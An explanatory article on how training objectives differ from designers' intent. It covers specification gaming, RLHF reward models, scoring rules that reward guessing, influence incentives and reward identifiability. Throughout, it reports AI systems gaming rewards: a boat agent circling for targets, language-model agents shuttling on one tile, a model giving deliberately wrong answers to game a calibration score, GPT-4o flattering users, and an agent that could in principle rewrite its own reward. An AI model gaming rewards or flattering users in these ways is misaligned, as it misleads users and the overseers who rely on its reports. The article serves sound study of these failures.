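# Recovering What a Training Objective Actually Asks For

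## Intended, encoded and learned behaviour

A training objective is the number that a machine-learning procedure raises or lowers as it adjusts a system, together with the data or environment used to compute that number. Designers choose an objective to get a certain behaviour, such as a chatbot giving useful answers. They can seldom specify that behaviour exactly, so they use something measurable that they expect to go along with it. The behaviour that scores best on this measure may not be the one they intended, and people often find out what it is only after training. Recovering what an objective asks for means working out, from the objective itself, which behaviour scores best and how much can be inferred about what the designers wanted.

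### The boat race

In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most people would say the point is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

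The intended specification is the behaviour the designers want, which in CoastRunners was finishing the race. The encoded specification is the set of behaviours that score best under the objective as written, along with the objective's ranking of all the others. Because the game awarded points for hitting targets, staying in the lagoon ranked above an ordinary finish. The learned behaviour is what the trained system does. The CoastRunners agent's behaviour roughly matched the encoded specification, which differed from the intended one.

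Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, made almost the same distinctions, using the terms ideal, design and revealed specification. Their design specification is the proxy the designer writes down. The encoded specification is what follows from that proxy, which is harder to see. For example, everyone on the OpenAI team could have read the scoring rule, but nobody had noticed that it rewarded circling in the lagoon.

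The evidence supports the claim that looping in the lagoon scores higher than any normal finish. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the slightly stronger claim that the rewards for targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. OpenAI reported no calculation of the highest possible score, so some stranger route might beat the loop, and settling the question takes a smaller game.

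### Rewards, policies and optima

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their boat race takes place on a five-by-five grid. In the layout printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the track is a ring of eight cells around a central wall, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side and a plain cell at each corner. The agent gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point with every step.

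The grid is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states (where the boat is), a set of actions (left, right, up, down), a rule giving the probability of each next state, a rule for the starting state, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Training raises reward and lowers loss, so changing the sign of either turns it into the other.

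The usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return, the average total reward it collects:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Four steps with rewards of 2, −1, 2 and −1 give a return of 2 without discounting ($\gamma=1$) and about 1.99 with $\gamma=0.9$. An optimum, or optimal policy, is a policy whose expected return no other policy exceeds, and there may be several.

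Leike and colleagues point out that a boat in the grid can earn as much by moving back and forth on and off one arrow tile as by driving around the track. A boat that starts in a corner and sails clockwise gains a net 2 on entering each arrow tile and loses 1 on reaching each corner. A corner separates every arrow tile from the next, so no route can collect the 2 on consecutive steps, and the highest possible total in a 100-step episode is 50. A boat that keeps moving on and off one arrow tile gets the same reward at every step as the boat sailing clockwise, so no discount factor could separate the two behaviours. Leike and colleagues also wrote a second function, hidden from the agent, to measure the net clockwise progress they wanted, and a boat going back and forth scores zero on it.

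The encoded specification of the grid race scores shuttling and completing laps equally, so something other than the reward must determine which behaviour a system learns. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the visible reward alone finds the shuttling trick. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the trick takes two moves to discover and a lap takes eight.

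Other learners have behaved differently on the same track. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models on it for 50 steps at a time without describing the reward to them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile and earned an average reward of 9.4 out of a possible 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed laps and averaged 24.1. The researchers had not trained either model on this reward, so the difference mainly reflects habits the models already had. When they trained smaller Qwen models directly on the rewards of several such grids, the visible reward rose but the hidden measure did not improve. They attribute this to the models settling early on whatever first earned reward.

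### When the formula is right

In CoastRunners, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that occurred without any such mistake in the reward function. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end of the level, competently dodging obstacles on the way.

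In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that failures of this type can occur even when the specification is correct, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to make the same point. The reward formula was correct, but it is much less clear that the specification was correct if it includes the training levels, as Krakovna and colleagues think it should. On those levels, running to the right also reached the coin, so the objective ranked the two behaviours equally and the agents learned one of them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward.

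Learned behaviour also departs from the encoded specification because training rarely reaches the optimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the belief that training does reach it, and divides the shortfall into three errors. Suppose the lowest possible average loss on real-world cases is 0.10. The best network of the chosen size might reach 0.12, the network that best fits the available data 0.15, and the network that training produces 0.18. The shortfall of 0.08 then consists of an approximation error of 0.02 (the networks are too limited), an estimation error of 0.03 (the data are finite) and an optimisation error of 0.03 (the search is imperfect).

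Maier and colleagues take all three errors to be at least zero. However, the optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early can produce a network that does better on new cases than the one that fits the data best. Their conclusion that real systems almost surely miss the optimum still holds for large networks, though how far they miss it and whether that matters vary from case to case. On an eight-cell track, a computer can find the optimum by checking every route.

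### Rewards learned from comparisons

Nobody can write a rule like "3 points per arrow tile" for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead bases the reward on human judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person preferred. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Then they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, developers used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement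 learning.

In decision-process terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one action, so there are no later rewards to discount.

The link between scores and preferences comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each response as having a single underlying strength that raters report with some noise. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

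$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater chose the one with the higher score. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. In both examples, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the response with the higher score and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all pairs.

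A reward model is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and it has loopholes of its own. Lambert describes language models that learn to produce long, confident answers which score well without being more helpful, and a typical training run in which the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls. (In April 2025 an update left OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering its users to an extreme degree.) The standard precaution is a penalty on drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from which reinforcement learning began. Training then raises

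$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets how much drifting costs.

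The penalty changes which policy maximises the objective. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores of 2 and 1, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A policy that always gives the better response earns an average reward of 2, and subtracting $\beta$ times its divergence of 0.69 leaves a total of 1.65. A policy that gives the better response 90 percent of the time earns 1.9 with a divergence of 0.37, for a total of 1.72. The total is highest at about 88 percent, so the optimal policy gives the worse response roughly one time in eight, which can't be determined from the reward model alone.

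Most RLHF still used such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert, but many developers of reasoning models, which are trained on questions with checkable answers, have dropped it.

### Three recovery tasks

The most direct task is to work out which behaviour scores best under an objective. For the grid race, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. For CoastRunners, the OpenAI team trained an agent and watched what it did, which is how most people learn what their objectives favour. Watching is an unreliable substitute for a derivation because the agent may have stopped at a behaviour that scores well but not best, or it may show only one of two behaviours that tie for the best score.

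A designer's intent does not follow from the objective, so inferring it takes a different sort of reasoning. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that stepping back and forth on one tile is not an equally valid way to earn reward. The reward of 3 does not rule it out. A person who sees four arrows pointing the same way around a ring will immediately guess that the agent should do laps, but that guess draws on the layout and on knowing what a race is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of guess into a method that treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind.

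An objective also has to be put into a form that a person can read. The grid's reward is already in that form. A reward model is a large network whose weights a reader can't interpret, so someone has to extract a description from it. Even a readable rule may not be enough, as the CoastRunners team found with "hitting targets earns points". A useful statement would also have to describe the behaviour that the rule favours.

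Which behaviour scores best depends on the environment and the class of models as well as the reward formula. If the grid's reward stays the same but all eight cells of the track have clockwise arrows, every step of a lap nets 2 points while shuttling still averages half a point per step, so the two no longer tie. The class of models matters when, for example, a policy cannot see the grid and picks each move by a fixed rule from its own last move. Such a policy can collect the full 50 points by alternating right and left. Shuttling is the best it can do, because a lap requires going straight on after some moves to the right and turning after others.

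The effect can be harder to spot when it comes from the training data. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants and trained on the résumés of people it had previously hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". A formula that rewards resemblance to past hires has no term for sex, so the tool learned this penalty from the résumés.

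## Which behaviour scores best under a given objective

A short calculation can often show which kind of answer scores best on average, even though no computer can check every answer a language model might give.

### Losses and the statistics they elicit

Suppose a program has to predict how many minutes late a train will be. The train is on time with probability 0.45, one minute late with probability 0.30 and ten minutes late with probability 0.25. After each journey the program incurs a loss that depends on its prediction $r$ and the actual delay $y$. Squared loss is $(r-y)^2$ and absolute loss is $|r-y|$. Zero-one loss is 0 if the prediction is exactly right and 1 otherwise. These are the expected losses for four predictions, with the lowest in each column in bold:

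| Prediction | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.30 | 2.80 | **0.55** |
| 1 | 20.70 | **2.70** | 0.70 |
| 2.8 | **17.46** | 3.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 69.30 | 7.20 | 0.75 |

No other number does better than the ones in bold. The expected squared loss is $17.46+(r-2.8)^2$, which is lowest at the mean delay of 2.8 minutes. With absolute loss, raising the prediction from 0 towards 1 increases the error when the train is on time (probability 0.45) and reduces it when the train is late (0.55), so the expected loss falls until the prediction reaches 1. Raising it beyond 1 increases the error with probability 0.75 and reduces it with probability 0.25, so the best prediction is 1, the median. Zero-one loss is lowest at the most probable delay, the mode, which is 0.

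"Predict the delay" therefore means something different under each loss. A railway that trained its program on squared loss would tell passengers to expect a delay of 2.8 minutes, even though no train is ever delayed by that amount.

The general theory is called property elicitation. In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2018) define a property as a function that assigns a value, such as the mean, to each probability distribution. A loss elicits a property if, for every distribution, the property's value is the only prediction that minimises expected loss. Squared loss elicits the mean, and absolute loss elicits the median. Other losses also elicit the mean, so the optimal prediction is not enough to identify the loss.

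Zero-one loss elicits the mode only when the outcomes are discrete. If the delay could be any fraction of a minute, every prediction would have zero chance of being exactly right, and so an expected loss of 1. No other loss elicits the mode of a continuous quantity either. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that under a fairly weak condition the mode also cannot be calculated from any finite list of properties that a loss does elicit.

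Similarly, no loss elicits the variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean. Suppose one did. A train that is always on time has a variance of 0, and so does a train that is always ten minutes late, so a report of 0 would have the lowest expected loss for each. Now let a coin toss decide each morning which of the two trains runs. The expected loss of any report is the average of its expected losses for the two trains. Since 0 is the best report for each train, it is also the best report for the average. But the delay is now 0 or 10 minutes with equal probability, which has a variance of 25, so the loss does not elicit the variance after all.

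If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must also have that value, a general condition that Frongillo and Kash credit to Osband. This means that each level set (the set of distributions that share a value) must be convex. The condition is not sufficient, since the mode satisfies it but is not elicitable.

A designer who wants the variance can still get it by having the program predict two numbers, the mean delay and the mean of the squared delay. Here these are 2.8 and 25.3, so the variance is $25.3-2.8^2=17.46$. Alternatively, the loss can use two independent journeys at a time, because the mean of half the squared difference between their delays is the variance. But if the program reports one number and the loss uses one outcome, no loss formula will make the variance the best-scoring report. Some intended specifications can't be achieved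 unless the designer changes what the system outputs or which data the loss uses.

### Grading without credit for abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that such confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, persist partly because most tests use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know".

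Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best choice. To prove this, suppose there are $n$ possible answers and the grader will accept at least one of them. The system assigns each answer a probability of being acceptable. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so the largest is at least $1/n$. Giving that answer earns at least $1/n$ of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. For example, a system with no information about somebody's birthday still scores 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date.

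The argument holds for any system, including one that is still unsure after searching the web. It requires that an acceptable answer exist, because otherwise guessing and abstaining both score 0. The argument also applies to training, since a developer can use the same grade as a reward. The expected reward on a question is then the model's pass rate, the probability that its sampled answer is correct. Some training methods in effect maximise a rescaled pass rate.

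The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the system's best answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the middle case, which would actually put the threshold at two thirds.) A system that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering under the 3-point penalty, so it should answer. Under the 9-point penalty it expects to lose a full point and should abstain.

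Conversely, a penalty of $L$ points sets a threshold of $L/(1+L)$, whether or not the designer intended one. *TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, starts from the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and derives that it sets the threshold at 0.5 for every question. That may suit a trivia quiz, but probably not a question about how many people a lift can carry. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and instead trains models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt.

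Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading was. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could still score below an invented answer. The sample is small, and abstaining would hardly make sense on some of these tests. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. The survey still supports the narrower claim that the best-known benchmark scores of the time gave models no incentive to admit ignorance.

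In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer. Both comparisons used the same responses, so the reversal came entirely from the scoring. The other three models showed the same reversal.

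### Training models to abstain

The optimum helps predict a trained system's behaviour only if training gets near it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) partly tested whether it does. They trained two small language models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and abstaining earned $r$ points, where $r$ varied between runs. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $2p-1$, so answering scores better than abstaining when $p$ is greater than $(1+r)/2$.

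| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row fits the calculation well. Random guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so abstaining is never better than answering at that threshold, and neither model abstained. Abstention then rises with the threshold, as it should. In the last row, Qwen was right on 82 percent of the questions it answered, which is above the 65 percent threshold, but an average can't show whether the model stopped answering at the right point.

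Granite's last row looks less like an optimum. Abstaining on everything scores 0.3 points per question. The Granite model from the row above got 15 questions in 100 right, got 6 wrong and abstained on 78, which would score 0.324 under the new reward. The gap is too small to prove much with a test set of around 100 questions, but it suggests that Granite abstained on some questions it should have answered.

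*KARL* (2026) reports that training with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often leads models to abstain on every question. It attributes this to the training method, which compares several sampled responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early in training, many of these groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score highest and are reinforced. The model learns to abstain before it has found the correct answers that would have scored higher.

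Training on the same objective can produce behaviours that score very differently under it, depending on the model's starting point. Granite initially abstained on only 0.03 percent of open-ended mathematics problems. After Jha and colleagues trained it with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained and got 66 percent right and 34 percent wrong, averaging 0.32 points. When they repeated the training after first teaching the model to abstain on questions it had previously got wrong, it abstained on 81 percent of the problems and averaged about −0.22 points.

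### When the system can influence the outcome

The calculations for the train assume that the prediction does not affect the delay. Rewards for calibration show what can go wrong when a model can influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model gives an answer along with its confidence $c$ that the answer is right, and the loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between $c$ and the grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, since the mean minimizes expected squared loss, and the expected loss is then $p(1-p)$. But the model also chooses the answer, and $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is zero, so it can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

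In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the Brier score alone brought a model to this optimum or very close to it. The model's accuracy fell from 31 percent to about 0.6 percent, while its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.009. The obvious fix is to add a reward for being correct. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) adds that this reward must have more weight than the one for calibration. With a bonus of only half a point, for example, an honest answer with a 40 percent chance of being right scores 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.24 = −0.04 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer still scores higher, at 0.

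The influence in that example is easy to see once someone points it out. Causal influence diagrams are a systematic way to look for such effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the system's decision, its utility (the reward it maximises) and the other relevant variables as nodes, with an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe when it decides. The arrows must not form a loop.

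One example is a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. Someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. The diagram has arrows to the reward from both the answer and the state of the world, because the reward depends on whether the answer matches what happens. It also has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because investors read the answer.

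Some invented numbers show why this last arrow matters. Suppose the company has a 30 percent chance of going bankrupt if nobody hears a prediction. If the system predicts bankruptcy, investors flee and the chance rises to 90 percent. If it predicts survival, the chance falls to 20 percent. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A forecaster with no influence would predict survival and be right 70 percent of the time. The question-answering system gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for predicting survival and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for predicting bankruptcy. The optimal policy is therefore to predict bankruptcy, even though the company would probably survive if nobody heard a prediction.

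Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the general concept. A system with decision $D$ has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D\right]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before deciding. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility the system would get if it kept its own decision but $X$ took the value that $X would have had under some decision $d$. In the bankruptcy example, the system still answers "bankrupt", but the world develops as if the system had answered "survives". The company then fails only 20 percent of the time, and the expected reward drops from 0.8 to −0.6. Because these two expected rewards differ, the system has an instrumental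 control incentive on the state of the world.

The graphical criterion can be applied without these numbers. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if some path along the arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility node. The question-answering system meets this criterion because its answer affects the world, which affects the reward. So does a recommender system rewarded for clicks, because the posts it shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions.

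For the question-answering system, the 2019 paper describes a remedy by Stuart Armstrong called a counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks a question, a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. On heads, they read it and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever the answer was. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with what happened and gives a reward of 1 or −1. Heads removes the arrow from the world to the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so neither case contains the full path. In the example, the chance of bankruptcy on tails is 30 percent, so the best answer is "survives". The coin's result must be hidden from the system, because every answer earns the same reward on heads. People also have to accept that the answer forecasts a world in which nobody reads it, so it may be less accurate once they do.

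### Variables that the best policy responds to

The same diagrams can show which variables affect the system's decision. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the student's grades, but gender does not affect grades. To check for response incentives, one first removes every arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful information to the others, which is tested formally using d-separation. The diagram allows a response incentive on a variable if and only if a path along the remaining arrows leads from that variable to the decision.

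The arrow from gender disappears because gender does not help to predict grades. The path from race through the school to the prediction remains, so an optimal predictor may have to respond to race without ever observing it. Amazon's recruiting tool similarly penalised women's résumés even though its formula had no term for sex. Everitt and colleagues prove that when a sensitive attribute has a response incentive, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that a different value of the attribute would have changed some of its decisions. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the path but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

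Response incentives are not always bad. A designer would want a system to respond to its shutdown button, for example.

### Wrong diagrams and imperfect agents

Both criteria are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. If the required path is missing, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, and if it is present, at least some choices do. The first guarantee is more useful, but it depends entirely on the diagram being right. For example, the counterfactual oracle stops working if an engineer reads an answer in a log that nobody was supposed to read, and sells shares because of it. Everitt and colleagues mention a less obvious case, a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the program run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward, and a diagram based on the rules of the game would have no arrow for it. The 2021 paper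 replies that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. Designers do choose what a system observes and what earns it reward, but they have much less control over how investors or users will react.

Even a correct diagram does not show how strong an incentive is or whether it changes the best decision. Suppose predicting bankruptcy raised the company's chance of failing only from 30 to 35 percent, and predicting survival left it at 30. The best answer would be "survives", as it would be for a forecaster with no influence. The diagram would still contain the path, and the incentive would still exist by the formal definition, because the system's reward would depend slightly on how its answer affects the world. A path is therefore a reason to do the calculation with realistic numbers, which are often hard to get.

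The absence of an incentive does not rule out harm either. The definition does not cover side effects, so a system may damage something that has no influence on its reward.

The definitions also describe only optimal policies. If nobody acted on the question-answering system's predictions during training, it had no chance to learn that announcing a prediction can make it come true, and it may never exploit this. Training can also leave a system short of an optimum even when it has some of the information it needs. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten language models and found internal signals that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones on average, with individual models ranging from 11 to 41 percent. A model would lose nothing by answering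 all of them under binary grading with no credit for abstaining, while a model that recognised them would answer none if there were any penalty for wrong answers. Developers usually train such models on several objectives in turn, so the optimum of any one objective is a poor predictor of how the models end up behaving.

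## What an objective leaves undetermined

One can often work out the best behaviour from a reward and an environment. Working backwards from the behaviour to the reward is harder, because many different rewards make the same behaviour best.

### Rewards that favour the same behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot with half of a customer's order. It can drive straight to the customer, or it can fetch the other half from a warehouse first. Delivering half an order earns a reward of 5, delivering a full order earns 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends on delivery. The route through the warehouse returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route returns 5, so the robot should go to the warehouse first.

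Now give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. With potentials of 2 at the depot, 10 at the warehouse and 0 at the customer's door, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
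| Depot to warehouse | 0 | 7 |
| Warehouse to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Depot to customer | 5 | 3 |
| Warehouse to depot | 0 | −8.2 |

The two rewards favour exactly the same behaviour. The warehouse route now returns 7 and the direct route 3, each 2 less than before. Yet someone who read only the last column would think that the robot's job was to reach the warehouse and that delivering a full order was worth nothing.

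This always happens, because the potentials cancel. Along a route through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, shaping changes the return by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The final state must have a potential of 0, and in a task that never ends the discount shrinks the first term to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

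The last row of the table matters because, without a penalty for leaving, a robot that received 7 for each arrival at the warehouse would do best to shuttle between the warehouse and the depot forever, much like the boat on its arrow tile. With the penalty of 8.2, a round trip yields 7 − 0.9 × 8.2 = −0.38.

### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

Researchers call the inference of a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of data could reveal about a reward. They assumed unlimited data and a known rule connecting the reward to the data. These are their main results for moves that the data can cover:

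| Data | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Flawless demonstrations | Everything except which moves are best |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and the division of reward among a move's random outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of a route | Nothing |
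| Error-free comparisons of any stretches | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

If the delivery robot always goes through the warehouse, the reward for delivering half an order could be 5, 8.9 or −100. A noisily rational robot reveals more because it sometimes makes mistakes. In the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a move is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the best return available after that move and $\beta$ sets how reliably the robot picks the better move. With $\beta=1$, the robot would drive straight to the customer 1.8 percent of the time if half an order earned 5, and 27 percent of the time if it earned 8. The original and shaped rewards still produce the same behavior, since both put the two routes 4 points apart.

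A rater who compares complete routes can't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one either, for the same reason. But a rater who compares the single move from depot to warehouse with doing nothing would be indifferent under the original reward and strongly favour the move under the shaped one. Noise in the rater's choices helps distinguish rewards here too, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are, while a rater who never erred would reveal only their order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

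Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless for computing the best policy in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they determine only the order of the outcomes. Suppose one option always leads to an outcome worth 5, and another leads with equal probability to outcomes worth 10 and 1. The gamble is better, with an average of 5.5. A reward that valued the same three outcomes at 5, 6 and 1 would rank them in the same order, but the gamble would average 3.5 and the sure option would be better.

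The ambiguity can do much more damage in a new environment. Suppose a road is icy half the time, and driving on it earns a reward of 4 when it is icy and 6 when it is clear. A reward of 1,010 for ice and −1,000 for a clear road has the same average of 5, so demonstrations on this road can't distinguish the two. In a town where the road is icy only 10 percent of the time, the first reward averages 5.8 and the second averages −799. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a move's outcome probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that move any average value. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the move's outcome. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

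The purpose of the inference also matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitating an expert doesn't require the expert's true reward, as long as the inferred reward helps with the imitation. The true reward is necessary for understanding what the expert was trying to achieve.

### When the planner is unknown

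These results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator plans. Suppose a human courier faces the same choices as the robot and always drives straight to the customer. Her behaviour is consistent with at least three explanations. She may plan well and care more about speed than about full orders. She may have the robot's original reward but look only one move ahead, where a reward of 5 beats 0. Or she may dislike delivering half orders but reliably choose the move that is worst by her own preferences.

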